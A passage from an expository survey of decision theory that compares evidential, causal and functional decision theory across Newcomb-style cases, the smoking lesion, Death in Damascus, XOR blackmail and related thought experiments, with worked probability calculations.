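The argument assumes that the lists exist and settle each detector's colour, with no influence passing between the detectors. It also assumes that the choice of settings does not influence the lists, which rules out backward causation, and that the quantum match rates still hold when the agent picks the settings deliberately. Together these assumptions imply that choices and lists are correlated without either influencing the other, for instance because something in the distant past shaped both. If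 the agent instead believes that one detector's setting influences the other detector's colour, the quantum rates are causal probabilities, the correlation is in C, and CDT declines the bet.

Ahmed and Adam Caulton (2014) distinguished eight hypotheses about what underlies the quantum correlations and argued that three of them bring CDT into conflict with the measured statistics. They extended the argument to anyone who gives any of the three a credence above zero, but conceded that many-worlds interpretations of quantum mechanics escape it. In the three-setting bet, even a small credence can be enough. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.01 to the hypothesis of correlated lists and 0.99 to influence between the detectors. For some pair of settings, CDT then puts the probability of a match at no less than 0.99 × 1/4 + 0.01 × 1/3, which is about 0.2508. If the payout is $3.99, that probability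 is just high enough for CDT to recommend a bet that loses a quarter of a cent on average.

A determined causal theorist can treat this as Newcomb's problem again. Whenever the agent loses, some other pair of settings would have matched on that list, so the agent could have done better. Unlike Newcomb's problem, the experiment is feasible and needs no predictor. But it depends on the hypothesis that the past arranges both experimenters' choices and their particles. Few physicists believe this, and an agent who rules it out, along with the other troublesome hypotheses, can follow CDT without losing money.

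### Newcomb's problem by ordinary means

People have doubted that anyone could build the predictor since Newcomb's problem was first posed. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that ordinary statistics would be enough, because EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time. Neal's predictor groups people by facts such as education, birthplace, height and brain volume, and has data on how often each group takes one box. In one example, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 13.9% of the larger group, it is right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

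To learn how the groups behave, the predictor would first have to convince many people that they were facing a predictor with a proven record. This would be expensive and dishonest, but possible. Shafir and Tversky did something similar with 40 students. After the students had answered a series of Prisoner's Dilemma questions, they read that a computer program had used their answers to predict their choice. No such program existed, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the answers, that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal cautions that these rates are probably too high, because the rule was chosen using the same 40 students, but even a much worse rule would be more than 50.05% accurate.

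Ensuring that the choice remains evidence for the person making it is harder. Someone who knew that they belonged to the larger group, and how the predictor treats that group, would put the chance of the million at 13.9% whatever they did. Group membership would screen off the choice, so EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. Participants must therefore be ignorant either of their group or of how it tends to choose. Partial ignorance is enough. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate, and a participant knows that their group makes up 20% of the population but has no idea how either group chooses. They should put the predictor's accuracy in their own case at about 63%, which is still more than enough for EDT and causal decision theory to conflict. Private knowledge is a bigger problem, since a participant who has thought of an unusual argument may doubt that they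 are typical of any group.

Neal thinks people who face such a predictor should take both boxes, and leads up to this with simpler cases. The first is the usual smoking lesion, which makes people want to smoke. In the second, the lesion instead affects which decision rule people follow. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, so no craving can screen off the choice, and smokers and abstainers differ only in how they decide. Neal thinks one should still smoke in this case.

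In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population and puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if it predicts that most people would take one box. Suppose the participants know that either 80% or 20% of people are one-boxers, and consider both equally likely. Someone who sees themselves as typical and takes one box should then be 80% confident that one-boxers are the majority, so EDT recommends taking one box. But either everyone gets the million or no one does, so two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers in the same population, and the argument that one-boxers end up richer fails in this case.

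However, it fails only within a single population. Across many populations, half of each kind, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because four out of five one-boxers would live where the box is full. Neal recognises a similar effect when members of different groups play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers that you have no control over which group you are in. This is the causal theorist's premise again, and the impersonal problem gives someone who doubts it no more reason to accept it than the original does.

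Neal's more distinctive point is about uncertainty over the common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, the cause is a lesion that you either have or don't have. In a realistic Newcomb problem, it could be a shared climate, related genes, a book that many people in town have read, or many other things. Neal argues that if you knew exactly which causes linked your choice to the forecast, you would take both boxes, and since this holds for every possible set of causes, you should also take both when you don't know. People who take one box may be engaging in the "quasi-magical thinking" that Shafir and Tversky described.

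Ahmed answers this kind of argument by saying that learning the causes changes the problem, because your choice is then no longer evidence about the box. So Neal's inference is sound if the sure-thing principle requires only causal independence, but not if it requires probabilistic independence.

### A predictor that runs you in advance

Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, since a choice can depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. If a detailed simulation of a person is conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, a participant cannot tell whether they are the person in the room or the earlier simulation. In the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box.

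Suppose your credence in being the simulation is 0.5, and let p be your credence that the other version of you takes one box. The probabilities of the million under an intervention are then:

| | If you are the simulation | If you are the real participant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1 | p | (1 + p)/2 |
| Take both boxes | 0 | p | p/2 |

The overall probabilities differ by 0.5, so the pair of one-boxing and the million is now in C. With the predictor who sorts people into groups, the difference was zero. CDT still follows the same rule and accepts the same kind of correlation. R gains this pair only because C does, so a causal theorist can take one box without admitting that any non-causal correlation counts.

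The pair remains in E, where the correlation is stronger. If the two versions choose alike with probability 0.99, the probability of the million is 0.995 conditional on taking one box and 0.005 conditional on taking both, a difference of 0.99. CDT counts only about half of this difference, the part that runs through your possible role as the simulation, but that is enough for it to favour one-boxing. One-boxing costs $1,000 if you are real and gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation, so its expected advantage is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT would favour one box whenever your credence in being the simulation exceeded 1 in 1,001.

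The result depends on what the simulation cares about. It will presumably cease to exist soon after choosing, so if it cares only about itself, it has no reason to take one box for the sake of the real participant's money, and CDT recommends both boxes as before. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being whose thoughts are nearly identical to the participant's. Someone who thinks no simulation could be conscious can also reject the result, and Neal would then treat the predictor like one who bases predictions on groups.

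The number of simulations matters too. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. If the other two are sure to take one box, your choice as a simulation makes no difference, so the possibility that you are real favours taking both. Neal finds a stable solution in which every version takes one box with a probability of about 0.99983. The real participant's expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box.

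This analysis leaves less for FDT to explain. The usual FDT argument for one-boxing assumes that the predictor models the agent's decision procedure, but a predictor who looks up education and height doesn't do that. If the predictor runs a conscious simulation, CDT already recommends taking one box. Neal allows that FDT might have an advantage in intermediate cases, where the predictor's model is too detailed to count as sorting people into groups but not detailed enough to be conscious.

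In the case of the two runs of one program, CDT still recommends against sending the money when you are uncertain which run you are. Whichever run you are, pressing the button sends $1,000,000 to the other and costs you $1,000, but has no causal influence on whether you get the million yourself. Neither run cares what the other receives. If the program cared equally about both runs, CDT would recommend sending, because one run's gain of $1,000,000 outweighs the other's loss of $1,000. As long as each run wants money only for itself, a recommendation to send has to rely on a correlation that is not in C.

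## Is evidential decision theory superstitious?

EDT counts every correlation in E, so it is superstitious if even one of them should not guide the agent's choice. An evidentialist can answer that the disputed correlation should count, as one-boxers usually say about the million in Newcomb's problem. For cases like the smoking lesion, many evidentialists instead say that an agent who understood their own choice would learn nothing from it about the lesion, so the correlation isn't in E and EDT doesn't count it.

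### Managing the news

Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which agents act to get good news about matters they can't control. In a passage that *Egan and Agents* quotes, he compared such agents to ostriches, because they turn down something good even though this does nothing to prevent the evil they fear. In the smoking lesion case, the EDT agent gives up the pleasure of smoking because people who abstain get cancer less often, even though abstaining has no effect on whether the agent has the lesion that causes the cancer.

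"News" here means evidence, not reassurance. EDT doesn't recommend taking a pill that makes you believe you are healthy, because taking it isn't evidence that you are. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept this point, which they credit to Arif Ahmed, but still think Lewis's charge is correct.

*Egan and Agents* takes a more everyday example from the philosopher Huw Price. A chocolate lover who suffers from migraines learns that a bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later brings on a migraine, and that the chocolate itself doesn't cause migraines. Suppose eating chocolate is worth 1, a migraine is worth −10, and the probability of a migraine is 0.5 given eating chocolate and 0.1 given abstaining. EDT values eating at 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining at −1, so it recommends abstaining. CDT recommends eating, which is better by 1 however likely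 the agent thinks a migraine is. Most people would agree with CDT here, including many who would hesitate over Newcomb's problem.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a repair. If the agent knows that some feature of the situation is causally independent of their choice, and that the choice is misleading evidence about it, they should calculate as if the feature were equally likely given either act. This gives the right advice about chocolate, but only by using credences that the agent doesn't have. Price, who defended EDT in *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991), questioned whether the chocolate lover's actual credences would differ between the acts.

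### The tickle defence

The simplest argument that they would not differ is the tickle defence. For the smoking lesion, it goes as follows:

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving.
2. The agent can tell whether they have the craving.
3. Among people with the craving, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the lesion, and the same is true among people without it.
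4. So, given what the agent already knows, smoking is no evidence about the lesion.

Step 3 follows from step 1 if the craving is the only link between the lesion and smoking. Suppose half of a group of 800 people have the lesion. The craving affects 350 of the 400 people with the lesion and 50 of the 400 without it. Among people with the craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it.

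| | Smoke | Of these, have the lesion | Abstain | Of these, have the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 360 | 315 (87.5%) | 40 | 35 (87.5%) |
| No craving | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 360 | 45 (12.5%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

The bottom row gives the same probabilities as the original example, 0.8 and 0.2, which led EDT to recommend abstaining. But an agent who feels the craving should use the top row. With the same utilities as before, smoking is worth 0.875 × (−9) + 0.125 × 1 = −7.75 and abstaining is worth 0.875 × (−10) = −8.75. EDT now recommends smoking, as CDT does, because the agent already had the bad news from the craving before choosing.

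The defence depends heavily on step 1. Suppose the lesion also weakens self-control a little, so that only 40 of the 50 lesion-free people with the craving smoke, instead of 45. Among people with the craving, about 88.7% of smokers and 77.8% of abstainers now have the lesion. The gap is just over 0.1, enough for EDT to recommend abstaining again.

### From tickles to metatickles

People don't always feel a craving or other recognisable sign of what is influencing them. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent doesn't need such a sign, because they know their own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a proposition that describes these a metatickle. Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through what the agent believes and wants.

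Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in symbols. Let L be the common cause and T the metatickle. If L affects the act A only through the agent's beliefs and desires, then

P(A|L, T) = P(A|not-L, T)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so

P(L|A, T) = P(L|not-A, T)

An agent who is certain of T can drop it from the formula, so the act is no evidence about L or about anything that L causes by another route. In Newcomb's problem, L is the brain state that the predictor examined. If L influences the choice only through beliefs and desires that the agent knows, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

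The common cause could also change the agent's decision rule. Eells thought a rational agent would consider this influence too weak to matter, because the agent's training and general make-up would overwhelm it. In Neal's second version of the smoking lesion, however, the lesion's influence on which decision rule people follow is strong enough to matter.

Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, whose choices have other influences or who can't tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that CDT is demanding too, since it asks agents to weigh every relevant hypothesis about causes, and that a fair comparison considers each theory at its best. That is a reasonable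 way to compare ideals, but a smoker with poor self-knowledge still gets the right advice from CDT and possibly the wrong advice from EDT.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose book had set out EDT, proposed a related remedy. He thought agents should evaluate acts with the credences they expect to have once they have decided, not the ones they start with. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has made a final decision to do it, no other act looks better.

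Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate and you have decided to take one box, so the million is 99% likely to be there. If your act would give no evidence beyond what your decision already gives, that probability stays the same whatever you do. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If you have instead decided to take both, one box is worth $10,000 and both are worth $11,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and a version of EDT that considers only ratifiable acts recommends it.

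*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses a case from Eells and William Harper that tests this requirement. A very accurate predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose option Z.

| | Forecast: Z | Forecast: not Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

Only Y is ratifiable. Someone who has decided on X should expect the forecast "not Z" and prefer Y, while someone who has decided on Z should expect the forecast "Z" and prefer X. Ordinary EDT recommends Z, which it values at nearly 4, compared with nearly 3 for Y and 1 for X. Requiring ratifiability therefore leads an evidentialist to choose an option that ordinary EDT values less, just as it does in Newcomb's problem.

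CDT recommends Y if the agent's credence in the forecast "Z" is below 1/3, Z if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and X if it is above 1/2. Eells and Harper thought Y was right in every case and that CDT needed a supplement. Armendt disagrees, since an act you would be happy to have decided on need not be the one with the best expected results given your current beliefs.

### Deliberation as a process

Eells also described how the agent acquires the relevant self-knowledge. In the version that *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) reports, a fully rational agent calculates the value of each act, leans towards one, and then recalculates, taking that leaning into account.

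Brian Skyrms showed that this process can get stuck. In his model, the agent's probability of choosing an act rises while that act has the higher expected value. The choice also becomes less informative as the agent becomes more certain of what they will do. For example, suppose the gap between P(million|one box) and P(million|two boxes) is 3.92 × x × (1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of taking both boxes. The gap is 0.98 when the agent is undecided and 0 when they are certain of either act.

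EDT favours one box while the probability of the $1,000,000 given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. An undecided agent leans towards one box until x, the agent's probability of taking both, falls to about 0.00026, where the two acts are equally good. If x fell any further, taking both would look better and x would rise again. The agent ends up almost sure to take one box, with what Skyrms called "those nagging Eellsian doubts". CDT doesn't permit one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

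Huttegger changes one assumption. In his model, the gap shrinks as deliberation continues, whatever the agent is currently inclined to do, because they keep learning about their own attitudes. An agent may lean towards one box at first, but eventually the gap falls below 0.001. From then on two boxes look better, and the agent becomes certain of taking both. Huttegger adds that Skyrms's stopping point is fragile, because if the agent thinks a little longer and the correlation weakens slightly, they move towards two-boxing. It is also odd to stop thinking just because two acts look equally good, when there may be more to learn about which is better.

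Huttegger doesn't claim that the gap always closes. It may stay open if you believe that the predictor knows something about how you make decisions that you can't discover by reflection. He says that an agent who believes this doesn't expect to act with "integrity", meaning purely on the basis of their credences, utilities and decision rule. But it isn't irrational to believe this, and many people would after watching a predictor succeed hundreds of times. EDT may then still recommend taking one box.

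### Death in Damascus

Khan tests Huttegger's model on a problem from Gibbard and Harper. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book already names the city where he will be, based on a reliable prediction of where she will go. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
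|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death's predictions are 99% accurate, the expected value under EDT is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for staying and 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9 for fleeing. Tereza will probably die either way, so she should stay and spare herself the journey.

CDT gives less stable advice. If Tereza's credence that Death is in Aleppo is q, staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q. Leaning towards fleeing raises q and makes staying look better, and leaning towards staying does the reverse, so neither act is ratifiable. The two acts have equal value when q is 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of fleeing of about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) Some causal theorists hold that a deliberating agent should end up at this point of equal value and, if she can, let a chance device choose for her.

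In Huttegger's model, let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and f the probability given that she flees. EDT is indifferent when 10s = 9 − 10f, or s + f = 0.9. At the start, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99. If deliberation moves them towards each other at the same rate, their sum stays at 1 and they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so Tereza becomes certain that she will stay, and EDT never reaches CDT's balance.

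The model works better in Newcomb's problem because EDT's indifference there depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, and deliberation shrinks that difference. In the Damascus case, indifference depends on their sum, which need not change. To match CDT, s and f would have to change at unequal rates and meet at 0.45 just when Tereza's probability of fleeing reached the causal theorist's figure. Khan reasonably questions these assumptions.

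Tereza's final state of mind is also strange. She is certain that she will stay and knows that Death is nearly always right, yet she gives only even odds to his being in Damascus. If she drew the obvious conclusion that he is almost certainly there, fleeing would be worth nearly 9 and staying nearly 0, and she would start to change her mind. The theories now disagree about what Tereza should believe about Death once she knows what she will do, and no longer about which correlations count, since a CDT agent with even odds would stay too. An evidentialist who only wants to avoid superstition can accept this, because the case against staying was never strong.

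### When a choice misfires

Even perfect self-knowledge covers only what the agent chooses, and people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. Armendt presents a Prisoner's Dilemma, devised by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which both players are prone to such slips, and when one slips, the other tends to slip too.

In a variant of the earlier game, each player can still send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000, but the players are similar people, not copies. Each chooses to take with probability 0.9, and knows their own attitudes so well that their choice tells them nothing about the other's. There is a 0.1 chance that both players slip and do the opposite of what they chose; otherwise neither slips. The other player then sends the money with probability 0.18, whichever option you choose. But if you actually send it, there is a good chance that you both slipped, and the other player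 probably chose to take, so a slip would make them send. The probability that they send is 0.5 given that you send and about 0.11 given that you take. Applied to acts, EDT therefore values sending at $500,000 and taking at about $111,000.

Eells and Elliott Sober replied that an agent who thinks their slips are correlated with the outcome has less reason to apply standards of rational choice. Armendt answered that choosing becomes pointless only when the agent is bound to perform the same act whatever they choose. In the example above, players carry out their choices 90% of the time, so it matters what they choose.

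The evidentialist can solve this more simply by evaluating choices instead of completed acts. Choosing to take is worth $180,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $180,900, and choosing to send is worth $180,100. EDT then recommends taking, as CDT does.

### Options as interventions

Glymour and Meek's proposal takes this idea further. On their view, the agent should condition on deciding to do A, and should treat the decision as an intervention, with no causes elsewhere in the diagram. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, writes the rule in roughly this form:

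V(A) = sum over outcomes of P(O|decide A) × U(O)

This is EDT's formula with a different description of the option. It gives CDT's verdicts because of the causal Markov condition, the principle that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or we have learned about a common effect. An intervention has no causes in the diagram, so it normally gives no evidence about anything except its effects. The million is then equally likely whether the agent decides on one box or two.

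The difficulty is that people in Newcomb's problem have excellent evidence that the predictor can foresee their decisions. Stern describes how a defender of the proposal can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you should choose as if your choice were genuine, even if you think it probably isn't.

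Stern finds two gaps in the argument. One concerns agents who already have evidence about the effects of their choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. Suppose also that the condition has a prior probability of 0.1, and that a baby is underweight with probability 0.9 if either cause is present and 0.1 if neither is. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is 0.5 if she doesn't smoke and only 0.1 if she does, because smoking would explain the low weight. Her choice is evidence about the baby's genes even if nothing caused it. EDT could therefore recommend taking up smoking, even though smoking wouldn't change those genes.

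The other gap is that an agent's credences need not follow the causal diagram. Just as one toss of the possibly two-headed coin was evidence about the next, deciding to take one box can be evidence about how likely the agent was to decide that way. Stern would fix this by requiring that all options have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. The choice would then provide no evidence about those chances. Stern finds this view attractive but leaves open whether it is true. The requirement is demanding, since upbringing and character usually make some options far more likely than others.

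In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow doubts that the proposal settles the dispute even if it works. EDT's recommendation depends on whether the predictor can foresee the choice, while CDT recommends taking both boxes either way. So the proposal gives evidentialists a reason to two-box by changing what they believe about their choices, but it doesn't show that the dispute between the two theories was about the nature of choice.

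### Where the correlations disappear

If one of these defences succeeds in a particular case, the disputed pair is no longer in E. It falls outside the upper bound, so EDT and CDT both leave it out.

This is plausible for the chocolate case and for most versions of the smoking lesion. A medical condition usually affects a deliberate choice by changing what people want, and people can often tell what they want. It is much less plausible for a predictor with a long record of success. Stern points out that such a predictor might consider both a person's inclinations and whether they will act on them. The defence also doesn't work well for two runs of one program. Each run may know all of its beliefs and desires without yet knowing what it will conclude from them, and its choice reveals what the other run has concluded from the same starting point.

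José Luis Bermúdez thinks that, in realistic cases, people can get all the available information about the prediction before they choose, so EDT and CDT agree. Gallow mentions voters and Calvinists as possible exceptions. For a Calvinist, resisting temptation is evidence of being among God's chosen. The voter case seems harder to explain away because a vote can be evidence about turnout even for a voter who knows their own motive, as in Quattrone and Tversky's imaginary election.

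Horwich (1985) argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that familiar decisions can't settle the dispute because the two theories agree about them. Newcomb's problem isn't ideal for testing Lewis's charge either. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT also recommends taking one box, for reasons unrelated to getting good news. A better test would be a case in which EDT follows a correlation that both CDT and FDT ignore.

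### XOR Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein described one such case in 2015. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and says that he sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The case is called XOR blackmail because "XOR", short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things is true. Should she pay when the letter arrives?

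If the predictor is never wrong, a recipient who pays has no termites and one who refuses has them. EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so it recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on the termites.

The correlation comes entirely from how the predictor selects the recipients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 houses have termites and half of the owners would pay.

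| | Houses | With termites | Letters sent | Letters to houses with termites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 500 | 5 | 495 | 0 |
| Would not pay | 500 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Termites are equally common among owners who would pay and owners who wouldn't, and are correlated with refusing only among people who get the letter. Owners who would pay lose an average of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for the others.

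EDT still recommends paying if the predictor is only 99% accurate, because a recipient's probability of having termites is then 0.5 if she refuses and about 0.0001 if she pays. But the predictor must have information that she lacks. If it relied only on her beliefs and desires, and she knew these as well as it did, the tickle defence would apply and EDT would recommend refusing.

A commenter on the gears to ascension's forum post *Found Paper* (2023) gives the natural evidentialist reply. Once the letter has arrived, only two possibilities remain: she pays and has no termites, or she refuses and has them. Recipients who pay always end up $999,000 better off than recipients who refuse. Before any letter arrives, EDT would advise her to commit to refusing, because that is worth $990 on the figures above. On this view, EDT gives good advice at both times, and its advice changes because the letter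 gives her new evidence.

The reply is consistent, and it resembles the argument for taking one box because one-boxers end up richer. But its comparison of payers with refusers includes only homeowners who receive the letter, and the predictor sends no letter to payers who have termites or refusers who don't. A homeowner who knows how the letters are sent knows that this selection is why payers seem better off.

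### Paying for a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case with no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in secret. If it lands heads, they will release their captive, John, unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before they do either, John goes through two rounds. In each round he sees a red or green light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light in any later round is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds. John is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

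Paying can't change how the coin landed, and both CDT and FDT advise against it, but EDT recommends it. If John pays now, he can infer that if he saw red in the first round, he paid then too. The light in front of him might therefore be red only because he rigged it, which makes it weaker evidence of tails.

To calculate the effect, Isaacs and Levinstein add that one of the two lights is bright and the other dim, in random order. Among 1,000 captives whose coin landed tails and 1,000 whose coin landed heads, 900 of the first group and 100 of the second see a dim red light if nobody pays. If everybody pays whenever they see red, those numbers rise to 945 and 145. A captive who sees a dim red light should therefore expect torture with probability 900/1,000 = 0.9 if he doesn't pay and 945/1,090, or about 0.867, if he does. If John would give $1,000,000 to avoid torture, this difference is worth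 about $33,000 according to EDT, far more than the $2 he might spend in all.

The difference in brightness avoids a technical objection. On one view of evidence, when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once. In the original version, the probability of torture would then be about 0.839 whether or not he pays, so EDT would recommend keeping the dollar. When the two lights look different, John never has the same experience twice, so the objection doesn't apply.

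EDT sometimes recommends paying to avoid information for a better reason. The player in Wells's game pays not to see the light because seeing it would lead them to make a choice they now think is bad. John has no later choice to make. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each migraine and pays the company for extra false warnings so that each one will be less alarming. EDT doesn't recommend buying false warnings for the future, since they wouldn't change the risk of migraines. It does recommend paying now if paying now is evidence of having paid in the past.

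An evidentialist could accept the verdict and point out that a dim red light precedes torture less often for payers than for non-payers. This defence is much weaker than the corresponding one for XOR Blackmail, where recipients who pay end up better off than those who refuse. Here the kidnappers torture half of the captives who would pay and half of those who wouldn't, and the proportion is the same even among captives who see red at least once. A red light precedes torture less often for payers only because they see more red lights.

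The tickle defence doesn't help either. John's choice matters as evidence about what he chose before, and he is certain that the two choices match. However much he knows about his inclinations, his choice is still evidence about the earlier one unless he already knows from them what he will choose.

A better reply for the evidentialist is to require that choices be ratifiable. Suppose John has decided to pay. His probability of torture is then 0.867, and keeping the dollar after all wouldn't raise it, so paying isn't ratifiable. If he has decided not to pay, the probability is 0.9 and paying wouldn't lower it, so not paying is ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this requirement would probably change EDT's verdict, but they reject it because it sometimes rules out every act, as it does for Tereza. It is also a problem for the evidentialist because it recommends taking both boxes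 in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor can also foresee when people will fail to act on their decisions.

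## Theories that count some non-causal correlations

In Newcomb's problem and in the smoking lesion case, your choice is evidence about something you can't influence. CDT ignores that evidence in both cases, and EDT uses it in both unless your self-knowledge screens it off. Yet many people would like to take one box and also smoke. Nozick asked in 1969 what difference between the two kinds of case could justify that combination, and several theories now offer different answers.

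### Correlations through the decision procedure

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) takes up Nozick's question with a version of the lesion case about chewing gum. A gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. As with the drug that the sickest patients take most often, chewers die more often than non-chewers even though chewing lowers everyone's risk.

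Before the predictor examined them, a CDT agent who could bind themselves to a future act would bind themselves to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. They would see no point in binding themselves to avoid gum, since that wouldn't remove the gene. So the two cases differ even by CDT's own standards. A causal theorist can still deny that the difference matters once the predictor has left, because leaving $1,000 behind at that point won't cause the box to be full.

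Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation and gives that output its own node in the causal diagram. Arrows run from this node to every physical process that carries out or models the computation. Its successor, FDT, keeps this idea. The agent evaluates each possible output by setting the node to that output and working out what would follow.

*Functional Decision Theory* calls the relation that these arrows represent subjunctive dependence. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336 because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other or on anything they share, so FDT doesn't count that correlation. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A clerk who copies down a calculator's answer, for example,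 would have written something else if the answer had been different.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses a model of the agent, so the procedure's output has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" makes the million 99% likely, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely. FDT therefore assigns the same values as EDT, $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing, and recommends taking one box.

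The smoking lesion needs a more careful model, because the lesion affects what the agent wants. *Functional Decision Theory* works through a version in which 99% of people with the lesion die of cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. Survival is worth $1,000,000. Smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to everyone else. Each set of preferences has its own procedure, and the agent doesn't know which preferences they have, so they don't know which procedure they are running.

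Consider an agent who in fact has the lesion and whose credence in having it is 0.5. Suppose they expect people without the lesion to abstain. Setting their own procedure's output to "smoke" leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.5, since no arrow runs from the output to the lesion. Then

smoke: 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500

abstain: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

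The agent smokes, with an advantage of $500. This is half of what smoking is worth because this procedure controls the act only if the agent has the lesion.

FDT also ignores correlations that come from slips. Suppose you can take $1 or $100, and very rarely a cosmic ray strikes your brain and reverses your choice. Anyone struck needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who is almost certain that they will take $1 regards taking $100 as a sign of a ray, values it at about −$900 and takes the $1. An EDT agent who is almost certain that they will take $100 takes it, because taking $1 would then be the sign of a ray. FDT and CDT recommend taking the $100 whatever the agent expects.

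### When are two procedures the same?

Logic determines a function's output on a given input, so if the agent's procedure outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem, there is no possible world in which the same procedure outputs "two boxes" on the same input. FDT nevertheless requires the agent to work out what would follow if it did. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may turn out to be contradictory. This suggests that such reasoning can make sense, but it doesn't give the agent a method for doing it.

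The paper considers having the agent ask instead what would happen if it used some other function to decide. This doesn't avoid the difficulty. The predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which is again logically impossible. FDT therefore takes the diagram of what depends on what as an input, and the paper describes discovering such diagrams as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

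The treatment of the lesion shows why the diagram is hard to draw. Under it, agents with different preferences run different procedures, and one procedure's output can change while the other's stays fixed. Applied strictly, this standard would also separate near-copies. In the game where each of two runs can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000, suppose the second run cares very slightly more about money than you do. Its procedure then has a different input from yours, so you could hold its choice fixed and take the $1,000, even though the two calculations would be almost identical at every step. A looser standard would link the near-copies, but its defenders would have to explain why it doesn't also link a smoker who likes smoking to one who doesn't.

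With predictors, the same question is a matter of degree. Suppose a predictor models your procedure perfectly with probability w and otherwise, like the predictor in Neal's examples, goes by your education and height. Changing your procedure's output from two boxes to one raises the probability of the million by w, and FDT ignores any further correlation due to your education and height. It recommends one box if w × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so w only has to exceed 0.001. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, w would have to exceed 0.5. FDT's recommendation would then depend on how the predictor works, which you can't tell from its success rate alone.

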